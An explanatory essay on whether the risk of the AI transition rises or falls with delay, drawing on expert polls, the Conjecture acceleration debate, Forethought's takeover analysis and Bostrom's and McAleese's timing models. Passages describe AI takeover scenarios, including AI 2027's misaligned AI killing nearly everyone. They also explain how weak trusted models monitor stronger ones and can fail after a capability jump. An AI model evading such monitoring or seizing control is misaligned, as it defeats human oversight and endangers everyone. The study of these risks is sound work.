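# Is the Risk of the AI Transition Rising or Falling Over Time?

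## What it means for AI risk to rise or fall with time

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from assisting people to outperforming them at nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers and company leaders think it could end in an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. They disagree about whether a later transition would be safer. If it would be, slowing AI development reduces the danger, but if a later transition would be more dangerous, slowing down increases the danger and speeding up may be the cautious choice.

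The transition may be close. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that AI models had gone in only four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the models' general ability keeps growing with computing power for another year or two.

Transition risk is the probability that the AI transition ends in irreversible catastrophe if it happens on a given date. Background risk is the yearly chance, before the transition, of such a catastrophe from other causes, such as pandemics or nuclear war. The two should be considered together because a transition that goes well could remove much of the background risk, and delaying it would delay that benefit. Very capable AI acting in humanity's interest might, for example, counter new bioweapons or help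 governments avoid a war.

Whether the AI is on humanity's side depends on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Interpretability is research into what happens inside an AI model, so that people can check its reasons and aims instead of inferring them from its behavior. Both take researchers, computing power and time.

One side of the dispute holds that transition risk falls as the years pass because people have more time to prepare. Alignment researchers learn more each year, and more people join them. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, adds that the work becomes more relevant as the transition approaches, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the techniques that will matter. Laws and political institutions, which change far more slowly than AI does, also get time to catch up.

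The other side holds that transition risk rises over time. States that see AI as a route to military dominance race harder as that dominance seems closer. More companies reach the frontier, and each newcomer gives the others a reason to cut corners. A government that would cooperate today may be out of office or at war in five years. A pause could also create an overhang, a stock of unused chips or methods that allows a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ends. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the danger as depending on market structure and institutions as well as technical factors, and market structure and institutions can get worse while the science improves.

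Many people accept arguments on both sides. In an essay that Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarized in January 2026, Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. These views are consistent because safety work can lower the risk in the same year that rivalry raises it. Whether the risk rises or falls overall depends on which effect is larger.

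### When waiting helps

Suppose the world could choose the date of the transition, T years from now. Write b for the background risk per year and R(T) for the transition risk at date T. The chance of reaching date T without a catastrophe is exp(−bT), and the chance of then getting through the transition is 1 − R(T). The chance of coming through both is

V(T) = exp(−bT) × (1 − R(T)).

Waiting a little longer helps as long as V is still rising. Its rate of change is

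V′(T) = exp(−bT) × [−R′(T) − b(1 − R(T))],

where R′(T) is the yearly change in transition risk, negative when the risk is falling. The exponential is always positive, so V rises exactly when

−R′(T) / (1 − R(T)) > b.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) credits a 2021 model by Binder with a trade-off in which the best time for the AI transition comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement has dropped to the level of the background hazard. That rate is the yearly fall in transition risk divided by the present chance of success.

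McAleese roughly guesses that a year of alignment research lowers transition risk by one percentage point. If transition risk is now 20 percent and background risk is 0.3 percent a year, waiting helps, because the one-point fall divided by the 0.80 probability of success is 1.25 percent, well above 0.3 percent. Calculating the overall chance of success gives the same answer. It is 80 percent for a transition today and 80.8 percent for a transition in a year, which is the 99.7 percent chance of surviving the year's background risk times the 81 percent chance that the transition then succeeds.

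The dispute between the two sides concerns R′, which has two parts. Let s be the yearly reduction in risk from safety progress and w the yearly increase from worsening conditions, so that R′ = w − s. The condition becomes

(s − w) / (1 − R) > b.

If rivalry adds one point a year while safety research removes one, the risk stays at 20 percent and the left side is zero. Waiting a year then lowers the chance of coming through from 80 to 79.8 percent because of the year's background risk. Waiting can be a mistake even when transition risk is falling. With these numbers, transition risk must fall by more than 0.24 points a year (0.3 percent of 80) for waiting to help, so waiting hurts once rivalry adds more than 0.76 points.

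A background risk of 0.3 percent a year compounds to about 26 percent over a century. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites much lower odds per century from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*: about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, the same for climate change, 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 30 for engineered ones. Those add up to less than 4 percent a century, or about 0.04 percent a year. Even if that is doubled to allow for unforeseen dangers, 0.3 percent looks high, which favors the case for haste. But Ord's odds are one careful person's judgment, and nearly all of the total comes from engineered pandemics, a danger that could grow quickly.

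The right value of b also depends on whose survival counts, so two people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about timing. Ord's odds concern humanity as a whole. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people now alive, for whom ordinary death is also a background risk, and puts their average remaining life at 40 years without very advanced AI. That corresponds to roughly 2.5 percent a year, twice the 1.25 percent in the example, and at that rate the same steady fall in transition risk no longer justifies the wait.

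The other input, s, is even harder to estimate. It depends on safety productivity, which is how much a unit of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) notes that nobody has measured this in units of hazard. McAleese arrived at one percentage point a year by assuming that a 50 percent risk would take about 50 years to remove, and called the estimate very uncertain.

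The condition compares rates at one moment, so whether waiting is worthwhile can change over time. Suppose safety research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 20 percent, it falls by one percentage point in the first year and by less each year after. With b still at 0.3 percent, waiting is worthwhile for about 25 years, until the risk has fallen to 5.7 percent. Conversely, if an international agreement takes three years to negotiate and then sharply lowers the risk, a four-year wait may be worthwhile even though each of the first two years looks wasted when judged alone.

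### State hazard and step hazard

In practice, AI advances through many levels of capability, although the discussion so far has treated the transition as a single event with a single probability. Developers run each model for a while before they build a stronger one. Danger can come from running the current model or from building the next one.

State hazard is danger that builds up with each month spent at a given level of AI capability. In Gan's account, a model with unintended aims could do harm in any month that it is running, so longer use means more chances of disaster. Step hazard is danger that comes with each advance to a more capable model, however fast the advance is. It comes from training a system whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan compares state hazard to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain, and step hazard to the danger of each stretch climbed. According to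 EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, the distinction appears to originate in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), although some mentions are older.

A small example shows how speed enters. Suppose a certain model carries a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe for each month in use, and the advance to its successor carries a 3 percent chance. If developers spend six months at that level, they accumulate about 1.2 percent of state hazard and then 3 percent of step hazard. If they go half as fast and spend twelve months there, the state hazard doubles to 2.4 percent. The step hazard is still 3 percent, because they make the same advance. Gan writes the sum for a whole climb, before counting any safety research, as

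H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF,

where F is capability, running from 0 at the start of the climb to 1 at the end, h is the hazard per month of running a model of capability F, t′ is the number of months spent per unit of capability, and k is the hazard per unit of capability gained. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). Speed appears only in t′, so slowing down raises the state term and leaves the step term alone. A full pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but the same advance is still waiting at the end.

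By itself, this is an argument for speed, and *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) develops it for technology in general. Faster progress shortens the time spent in every dangerous state, and changing only the date of a risky experiment doesn't change its odds. The paper limits this result to cases where everything that affects the danger speeds up together. If policies and protective tools improve on their own schedule, faster technology arrives when they are less developed and weaker, and the paper constructs a case in which acceleration reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero.

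The same limit applies to slowing AI. Extra months reduce step hazard only if people use them to learn how to make the next model safer. A slowdown can therefore lower both kinds of hazard if alignment research continues at full strength. If safety researchers stop work too, the slowdown adds state hazard and does little to reduce step hazard.

If the world waits while capable systems are already running, the yearly state hazard from those systems must also be added to b on the right-hand side of the waiting condition. In the example, safety progress was worth 1.25 percent a year against a background risk of 0.3 percent, so the condition holds only if state hazard is below 0.95 percent a year. A delay that begins while models are still fairly harmless would meet the condition, but the same delay might not if the models in use were already dangerous.

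### Late arrival, delay, and slowing alone

The words "given the date at which it happens" in the definition of transition risk have two readings, and people arguing about timing often switch between them. The first is how likely catastrophe is if AI turns out to arrive in the 2040s, which a forecaster can estimate. The second is how much the likelihood of catastrophe would change if governments or companies delayed AI until the 2040s, which a policymaker needs to know. A forecaster who in 2022 gave lower odds of catastrophe for each later arrival period was estimating the first quantity, but the R(T) in the waiting condition has to be the second.

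The change in forecast risk between an early and a late arrival date can differ greatly from the effect of delaying AI, because late arrival is itself evidence about the technology. Suppose AI is either easy to build with current methods, in which case it arrives in 2030 and carries a 30 percent risk, or hard to build without a different and more transparent design, in which case it arrives in 2045 and carries a 10 percent risk. A forecaster will report that risk falls from 30 to 10 percent between the two dates. Now suppose AI is in fact easy to build and governments hold it back until 2045. If the danger lies in the method and nobody has found a better one, the risk is still 30 percent, so the delay has not reduced it.

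The same error can also make delay look harmful. AI might arrive late because a war destroyed the factories that make advanced chips, leaving the world hostile and suspicious. Forecasts for late arrival would look grim for that reason, even if a peaceful, negotiated delay of the same length would have made the transition safer. The effect of a delay therefore depends on its cause. A treaty, a recession and a war can each postpone AI by three years, but they would leave AI safety research and relations between states in very different conditions.

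If only the front-runner slows down, the effect depends on its lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's current capability. Gan cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading frontier halted. If the front-runner stops for six months while the rival carries on, the transition is delayed by up to six months and the front-runner keeps half its lead. If the front-runner stops for two years, the rival catches up after one and sets the pace from then on. The transition is therefore delayed by roughly a year, however much longer the front-runner waits, and the safety of the first very capable system depends on the rival's precautions.

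If every developer slows by two years, the transition happens a full two years later and nobody gives up a lead. The estimate of w also changes, because an agreement that all sides keep may ease the rivalry that was making conditions worse, while a halt by one company may encourage the others to hurry. Evidence that a coordinated slowdown would reduce risk is therefore weak support for stopping alone, and the possible harm from a lone halt is an equally weak argument against coordination. Proposals for pacing, which means deliberately moderating when developers build AI above a given capability without necessarily stopping, often combine unilateral and coordinated action. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common "until shared safety bars are established" and wants governments to make international coordination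 a top priority.

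## Expert judgment on whether later is safer

No AI transition has happened yet, so much of the evidence on timing consists of judgments by people who study AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization investigating the risks of AI, recorded an early one in *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015). Christiano, then a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley and later a prominent alignment researcher, thought that faster AI progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI. He also thought that other considerations offset this, such as the possibility of using AI against other existential risks, and he was highly uncertain about the overall effect.

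Christiano was more definite about who should take part in AI research. He expected the danger to fall if a funder worried about safety began paying for it, even if some of the work brought very advanced AI closer, because the funder might push the field toward safety. On this view, an earlier transition can be safer if the people building the AI are more careful.

### The dispute over deliberate acceleration

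By 2023 some researchers had become much surer that speed was harmful. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that anyone who sees more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work) should find it obviously bad to speed up public progress toward AGI. The essay responds to two arguments by alignment researchers, including Christiano, who thought that some acceleration did little harm or even helped.

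One argument is that a discovery matters little if somebody else would soon have made it. Christiano applied this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He thought other developers were increasingly certain to use the method anyway, so safety researchers who worked on it added only a little to total progress. Conjecture replies that progress compounds, so a small early advance can bring the first lethal system much closer. It adds that if many alignment researchers reasoned this way, together they would speed up progress a lot.

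The reply about compounding fails in a simple exponential model. Suppose capability C grows as C(t) = C₀ exp(kt), and a discovery suddenly multiplies it by 1 + g. Every later level of capability then arrives earlier by

ln(1 + g) / k

years. If capability doubles every year, k is 0.69, and a 10 percent jump brings every later date forward by about 50 days. The shift is 50 days whether the jump comes this year or ten years from now. A critic made essentially this objection in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, pointing out that the time lost is just the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. The "small" early increase in Conjecture's graph, the critic added, was really worth a third to a half of all the time remaining before catastrophe.

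Conjecture's defenders answered that the graph was only an illustration and that a discovery can attract investment, which grows from year to year. An early push would matter more than a late one only if growth were faster than exponential, and nobody in the exchange fitted such a model to data. Conjecture's point that small shifts add up is stronger, since seven separate 50-day shifts would use up almost a year.

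The other argument concerns overhangs. Christiano held that if safety researchers avoided the human-feedback method, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they saw their mistake. Conjecture objects that removing an overhang just means finding new capabilities sooner. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture says that a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it spread, and that AI companies began training models to use it once it was public. One commenter doubted that the obscurity had delayed progress, since the trick caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it.

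Conjecture also appeals to step hazard. It says each advance made without solving alignment is like rolling a die that is increasingly weighted against humanity.

Conjecture wants a higher standard of proof for arguments that favor acceleration, because people can gain money and prestige by finding them and because a single group can act on them alone. A critic who had worked on alignment at DeepMind reported feeling mostly the opposite pressures, such as discomfort at contributing to a problem that could end humanity. Incentives probably differ between workplaces. They are a reason to examine arguments for acceleration closely, but they don't show whether those arguments are right.

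### Why the answer may have changed around GPT-3

Another participant in the same 2023 discussion thought that faster progress had once been good but probably became harmful around GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. If developers had built GPT-3 in 2010, they might have reached the 2023 level of capability by about 2018, then progressed more slowly because they had already made the easy gains. The world would then have had more time to respond while working with systems worth studying.

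The reasoning depends on how much a year is worth at different times. The commenter found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today brings the transition forward by only half a year, because chip production, investment and the training of new researchers take time of their own. The world therefore loses a year now and gets half a year back later. Write v₁ for the value of a year now, v₂ for the value of a year close to the transition, and r for the fraction of a year that comes back. Acceleration helps when

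r × v₂ > v₁.

If r is one half, trading away a present year makes sense only if a later year is worth more than twice as much. That was easy to believe in 2010, when there were no powerful models to study. The commenter thought most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done close to the danger. As the transition approaches, the present year becomes valuable too, and the case for trading it away disappears.

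The commenter acknowledged that this could turn out to be wrong. If really good safety work had not yet begun by 2023 because researchers lacked systems in which to study the risks, then acceleration in 2023 may have helped.

The least well-supported number is r. A participant from AI Impacts, a research group, described preliminary work on past advances in AI and other technologies, in which a large advance seemed to have no effect on the proportional rate of progress afterwards. If that is right, r is close to zero, and a year lost to acceleration is never regained. But the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and the group had done no rigorous statistics, so this is weak evidence against a value of one half, which is itself a guess.

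Another estimate in the discussion put the harm from speeding up capabilities by a month at about ten times the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month, because many other things that matter for safety also need time. The ratio had been far lower in earlier years, when the wider world was doing little useful preparation. On this view, delay becomes more valuable as governments and companies begin to take AI seriously.

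Some participants still preferred speed because of background risk. One pointed to the war in Ukraine, nuclear proliferation and easier access to bioweapons, and asked whether someone who put the chance of catastrophe without AGI above 11 percent should gamble on AGI instead. The comparison needs a time period, because an 11 percent chance spread over a century is only about 0.12 percent a year, and a modest yearly improvement in AI safety would outweigh that.

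### Forecasts by arrival date

Those arguments concern the direction of the effect more than its size. In 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland knew of surveys on how likely an AI catastrophe was and on when AGI would arrive, but of none on how the risk depended on the arrival date. He invited readers of two online forums to estimate the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of five periods. The table gives some of their answers in percent, with forum usernames where people used them.

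| Forecaster | Before 2025 | 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95 | 90 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 73 | 53 | 41 | 30 | 28 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| Habryka | 92 | 92 | 89 | 87 | no answer |
| sbowman | 25 | 18 | 15 | 35 | 45 |
| matthew.vandermerwe | 28 | 36 | no answer | no answer | 63 |
| Median of everyone who answered | 86 | 72 | 65 | 45 | 34 |

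About 40 people answered each question. Two forecasters appear to have answered through two accounts, so the medians count each person once. Thirty-one people answered all five questions, and 30 of them gave a lower risk for the last period than for the first. The exception was sbowman, whose estimate falls until the 2030s and then triples. The median among those 31 people drops from 85 to 35 percent, so the fall does not come from different people answering different questions.

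The agreement on direction is striking, but the sample is poor. The respondents volunteered from communities where many people already saw AI as an existential threat, and some probably learned their views from one another. The poll also left AGI undefined, so two people giving the same number may have had different systems in mind. By most definitions AGI did not arrive before 2025, so nobody can ever check the estimates in the first column.

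The shape of a curve can also mislead about whether waiting is worthwhile. Waiting is worthwhile only if the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success exceeds the yearly background risk. Over the seven and a half years from the middle of the second period (mid-2027) to the middle of the third (2035), Lifland's estimated chance of success rises from 40 to 45 percent, or about 1.6 percent a year. Greenblatt's rises from 47 to 59 percent, or 3 percent a year. Habryka's curve looks nearly flat, but his estimated chance of success rises from 8 to 11 percent, or more than 4 percent a year. A pessimist whose risk estimates barely move can therefore have a stronger reason to wait than a moderate whose risk estimates fall steadily.

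All three rates are well above the 0.3 percent background risk in McAleese's example. Someone who counts only people now alive would use a background risk of roughly 2.5 percent a year, which would make Lifland's rate too low to justify waiting, though the other two would still be high enough. The rising curves favor earlier AI instead. Between 2035 and 2050, sbowman's estimated chance of success drops from 85 to 65 percent, a loss of 1.8 percent a year before any background risk. Neither sbowman nor vandermerwe explained the rise in the thread. Using any of these rates to judge a delay assumes that the answers describe the effect of delaying AI, whereas Lifland asked about AI that happened to arrive late.

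Lifland did explain his own figures. He put the chance of catastrophe at about 50 percent and divided the other 50 percent among three routes to success. He gave 10 percent to alignment being fairly easy, in which case timing would hardly matter. He gave another 20 percent to researchers solving it through hard technical work with little help from governance, probably by using weaker AI systems to align stronger ones, and he expected extra time to matter most in this case. In the remaining 20 percent, hard technical work would succeed only because strong coordination slowed AI down, giving people a long time with systems that were useful to study but not yet dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

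He was unsure whether a later date would help with coordination. It might bring more warning shots, accidents serious enough to alarm people but not catastrophic. It might also put developers with no interest in alignment in the lead. He guessed that on balance a later date would help slightly, which is partly why his curve slopes down so gently.

Lifland's later work has made the coordination route look harder. With Kokotajlo and others, he wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate coding and reach superintelligence about a year later. Chinese spies steal the leading American company's model, which leaves China only a few months behind. When signs of misalignment appear, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company races on and AI kills nearly everyone by 2030. In the other, it slows down briefly and humanity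 survives. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland recalled that the team had tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months. They struggled to make one realistic because a long slowdown required geopolitical assumptions that they found very hard to make.

This makes a long slowdown less likely under close competition, but it does not change the estimate of what one would achieve. It also helps explain how Lifland's group can consider extra time very valuable and still write a favorable ending with only a few months of it. Lifland conceded that the people in that ending could not be confident that things would go well.

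### Why takeover risk may fall

*Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a self-described rough note from the research organization Forethought, gives reasons rather than bare numbers. It examines which AI arrival dates offer people the best chance to do good, which requires comparing the danger at each date. It considers worlds in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It focuses mainly on AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, and concludes that takeover is quite likely to be less probable in the later worlds.

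Part of the case that later is safer is that resources for safety work grow over time. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which has funded and staffed much of this work, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. By 2045 the range would be about 6 to 55 times, which is too wide to be very informative. Forethought notes that the movement could also fizzle out or change its values. Forethought also expects governments and other institutions to take more interest in takeover risk.

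Knowledge would grow too. A transition in 2035 or 2045 would come after 8 or 18 more years of work in mathematics, computer security, philosophy and other fields, perhaps with help from AI at about the present level. That work might produce alignment methods or forms of governance that nobody has thought of yet. This argument holds as long as some of the knowledge is useful and people remember to apply it.

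Forethought also expects a later takeoff to be slower. Takeoff is the period between AI that can automate AI research and AI far beyond human ability. AI can improve itself through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories, and Forethought thinks developers will probably automate the faster of these processes first. An early takeoff would then come mainly from better software, while a later one would depend more on factories, which take longer to build. Takeoff would also be both later and slower if each improvement in AI turns out to be difficult.

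A slow takeoff matters because the most practical defenses use weaker, trusted models to control stronger ones. The weaker models can monitor the stronger models' behavior, help train them and harden important computer systems against attack. A weaker model has a fair chance of detecting problems if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, but after a jump in capability it may understand too little of what the stronger model is doing.

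The link between late AI and slow takeoff is much weaker evidence that a deliberate delay would slow takeoff, because such a delay does not make improvements harder to find. If chip factories kept expanding during the delay, takeoff could even be faster than it would have been in 2027. The arguments from resources and knowledge apply better to a deliberate delay, as long as researchers can keep working.

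### Whether today's AI and its developers are unusually safe

Some reasons for haste start from the idea that present conditions are good and may not last. Forethought regards one of these as the most convincing argument against its own conclusion. Today's models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of human values before developers train them to behave well. An AI that learned from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft would lack this understanding, and giving it human aims would probably be much harder. Superintelligence will probably come from the present kind of model if it comes soon, but after a long wait it might come from a worse kind.

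In the 2023 discussion, Conjecture's side, by contrast, considered the present approach of building single large general-purpose models one of the worse ones for safety, and thought the field had settled on it partly by historical accident. It thought that reasoning with explicit symbols, or dividing problems among smaller networks, might have been safer, but agreed that a system trained purely by reinforcement, without language, would be even less safe than present models.

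Both sides consider a language-based model safer than a pure game-player, but they disagree about what would replace it. Moving quickly is safer if the likely successor learns mainly by trial and error, while waiting is safer if researchers would use the time to find a more transparent design. The present approach may also lose some of its advantage as practice at achieving goals makes up more of a model's training, because this makes the model more like the StarCraft player, even if it began with human text. Forethought judges that the advantages of more time outweigh the safety of present models, but gives no figure for either.

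A similar argument concerns the people in charge. The 2023 essay *Are short timelines actually bad?* observes that the leading AI companies took safety more seriously than one might have expected. It cites Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had publicly described the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us." If AI came soon, such companies would probably still be ahead, and their caution over releases might set a standard for others. The essay adds that China might be a bigger player if the language-model boom had come ten years later, and that coordination is much harder between countries than within one. Even so, its author would have slowed AI at the time of writing, but was unsure about a complete five-year stop and would probably not have gone back to prevent the founding of OpenAI or DeepMind.

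Forethought argues that because many people in AI safety work at the leading companies or collaborate with them, their ideas have a fair chance of being used. It says this access would probably shrink if governments took over AI development, and would shrink further if the leading projects moved to China.

People who replied to the 2023 essay doubted parts of this. One thought Altman's warning was good for business because it reassured employees that their work was worthwhile, and noted that many safety-conscious staff had already left OpenAI. Another thought American companies were several years ahead of China but much closer to one another, so competition among them was the more pressing danger. On this view, the argument from China has force if the alternative to AI soon is AI in 30 years, but much less if it is AI in ten years.

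One participant in the discussion of Conjecture's essay judged OpenAI probably harmful on balance and Anthropic probably beneficial. In this person's view, both companies brought advanced AI closer, but Anthropic did so less and had a more credible claim to be safer than other developers. If the safety of a transition depends this much on which company leads, a general delay is a crude way to improve it, because it gives careful and careless developers the same extra time. The argument from good leaders also assumes that the same companies, with the same priorities, will still be ahead when the transition comes. That is a reasonable assumption over two years, though competition could change their behavior even in that time.

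### How much the future would be worth

Surviving the transition does not guarantee a good future, so Forethought separately estimates how much the future would be worth if AI does not take over, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable outcome. It multiplies the chances of avoiding several failures: fewer than 20 people controlling almost all the world's resources, some other global catastrophe, power passing to people with bad values, and people locking in their values too early or failing to bargain well with others. The note gives two sets of estimates, labelled Mia and Will.

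| Full automation of AI research | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both put the peak in 2035. They value the future after a transition that year roughly 30 to 50 percent more highly than after one in 2027, and 55 to 90 percent more highly than after one in 2045. In 2027 the largest problem is extreme concentration of power, because a fast takeoff could let one company or government pull far ahead of everyone else. In 2045 the largest problem is the greater influence of authoritarian governments, especially China's. Forethought expects the United States to lead in 2027 and probably in 2035, but thinks China is about as likely to lead in 2045.

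These figures can outweigh a large fall in takeover risk. The overall prospect is the chance of avoiding takeover multiplied by the value of the future that follows. On Mia's numbers, a 2045 transition beats a 2035 one only if the chance of avoiding takeover is 1.93 times as high. That is impossible if the chance for 2035 is already above 52 percent, because the chance for 2045 would have to exceed 100 percent. On Will's numbers, the required ratio is 1.58 and the limit is 63 percent.

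The median answers in Lifland's poll allow a rough test, although they concern AGI and any AI-caused catastrophe. They imply a 28 percent chance of success if AGI arrives in 2025–2030, 35 percent in 2030–2040 and 55 percent in 2040–2060. The last figure is 1.57 times the middle one, so 2035 beats 2045 easily on Mia's numbers and barely on Will's. On both sets of numbers, 2045 still beats 2027. On these estimates, even people who think takeover risk is falling steeply should regard the 2030s as at least as good a time as the 2040s.

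Considering only which country leads is enough to work out how much of this depends on China. Let q be the chance that China leads and a the value of a Chinese-led future as a share of an American-led one. The average value is then 1 − q(1 − a). Suppose q is 20 percent in 2035 and 50 percent in 2045. If a Chinese-led future is worth nothing, the average falls from 0.8 to 0.5, making 2035 1.6 times as good as 2045, which is about Will's ratio. If a Chinese-led future is worth half as much as an American-led one, the average falls only from 0.9 to 0.75, and the ratio is 1.2.

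The change of front-runner can therefore explain Will's result only if a Chinese lead would mean losing nearly everything. Even then, it can't explain Mia's ratio of 1.93 unless China has less than a 4 percent chance of leading in 2035, which does not fit Forethought's description of a "substantial possibility." Some other danger must be making 2045 worse. Forethought expects the years before superintelligence to be unusually risky, with engineered pandemics or a great-power war. To raise the ratio from 1.6 to 1.93 over ten years, those dangers would have to add almost 2 percent a year, about fifty times the rate implied by Toby Ord's odds. China's influence might also grow by more than its chance of leading, which would explain part of the gap.

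There are good reasons to doubt that a Chinese lead would forfeit nearly all of the future's value. The estimate assumes that in 2045 China will still be authoritarian and the United States will still be a democracy, but either could change in 20 years. American leadership also wouldn't prevent the danger that Forethought ranks first for 2027, since a handful of people in an American company or government could seize power too. The scoring method exaggerates the contrast because it mainly counts the chance of a nearly perfect future, so a decent but imperfect world under Chinese leadership scores close to zero. Someone who mainly cares about avoiding extinction and permanent tyranny would draw a much flatter curve.

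The argument for the estimate is that whoever controls the first superintelligence may keep control permanently. If so, even a modest difference in the values of the likely winners matters a great deal, and Forethought is right to include it. But the size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on politics two decades ahead, and neither Mia nor Will has a track record of forecasting politics.

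Forethought's researchers acknowledge that their ranking is fragile. Before doing the calculation, they thought the future would probably be worth more in the later worlds, but working through China's prospects changed their minds. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have ranked the short-timeline world highest. They are more confident that takeover risk falls with time, and that confidence does not depend on their estimates of value. The two results conflict only for people who count a lasting authoritarian victory as an irreversible catastrophe. For them, total risk could fall until the 2030s and then start to rise.

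## Mathematical models of when to build advanced AI

Forethought's ranking of dates was fragile because it combined many separate guesses. Mathematical models of timing also depend on guesses, but a reader can change one and see whether the conclusion still holds. The simplest models assume a single decision-maker with no rivals, who controls when the AI transition happens and is deciding how long to wait.

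### One percentage point a year

According to McAleese, each year of delay spent on alignment work might reduce AI risk by one percentage point, but it also prolongs exposure to other dangers that an aligned superintelligence could have prevented. Delay lowers total risk as long as those dangers add less than about one percentage point a year.

Using Toby Ord's odds, McAleese estimates that ongoing dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add about 0.003 percent risk a year, some 300 times less than the gain from alignment work. McAleese thinks that if these were the only dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without building up much risk.

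The risks from other new technologies are closer in size to the risk from AI. Besides the 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, Ord gives odds for this century of 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other human-made ones. Together that is about 8 percent, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. McAleese sees this as a possible reason to hurry, because an early aligned superintelligence could guide humanity past the other dangers. If it came late, humanity would have to survive them alone and then survive AI as well. But the risk in any one year is much smaller. Spread evenly, 8 percent a century is about 0.08 percent a year, a twelfth of the gain from alignment work. Even if all of it fell within one decade, it would add only 0.8 percentage points a year.

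The conclusion in favor of delay therefore depends on that one point, which comes from two guesses. One is that superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50 percent risk. In his 10 percent estimate, Ord assumes that people will first put serious effort into AI safety, while McAleese thinks the risk with no alignment work at all could be 90 percent or higher. McAleese chose a figure between the two because researchers had done a little alignment work by 2022.

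The other guess is that risk falls in a straight line, reaching almost zero after about 50 years. McAleese supposes that progress slows as researchers use up the easy problems, but that this is roughly offset as more people join and their work becomes more relevant. McAleese says that a method based on a year's progress and another based on the total time required agree on the one point. But McAleese gives no measurement of a year's progress, so the agreement is not independent support.

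McAleese replies that existential risks differ so much in size that an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough. That holds for asteroids and nuclear war, but a year of alignment work removes only about twelve times as much risk as new technologies add. If alignment would take 500 years, a year of work removes 0.1 percentage points, barely more than the 0.08 that new technologies add. The exact condition for waiting is somewhat easier to meet, because a pandemic that ends civilization adds no further loss if AI would have ended it anyway. At a 50 percent transition risk, this doubles the background risk needed to justify building AI sooner.

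### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom arrives at much shorter delays, mainly because he counts the people who would die of ordinary causes during a delay. He focuses on people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since old age and disease will kill these people if nobody builds it.

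His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, which leaves people an average of 40 years. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people longer lives on average when

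(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. The result leans heavily on the medicine. If success added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

The choice of date brings in safety progress. Suppose the risk P shrinks by the same proportion each year. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40), m₁ for the rate after a successful one (1/1,400) and λ for the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks. A fall of 10 percent a year makes λ about 0.105. Expected life is longest if the launch happens once the risk has dropped to

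P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ).

Faster safety progress lowers this threshold because each extra year removes more risk. The table gives the threshold and some of the waiting times that Bostrom calculates.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% risk | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
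| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
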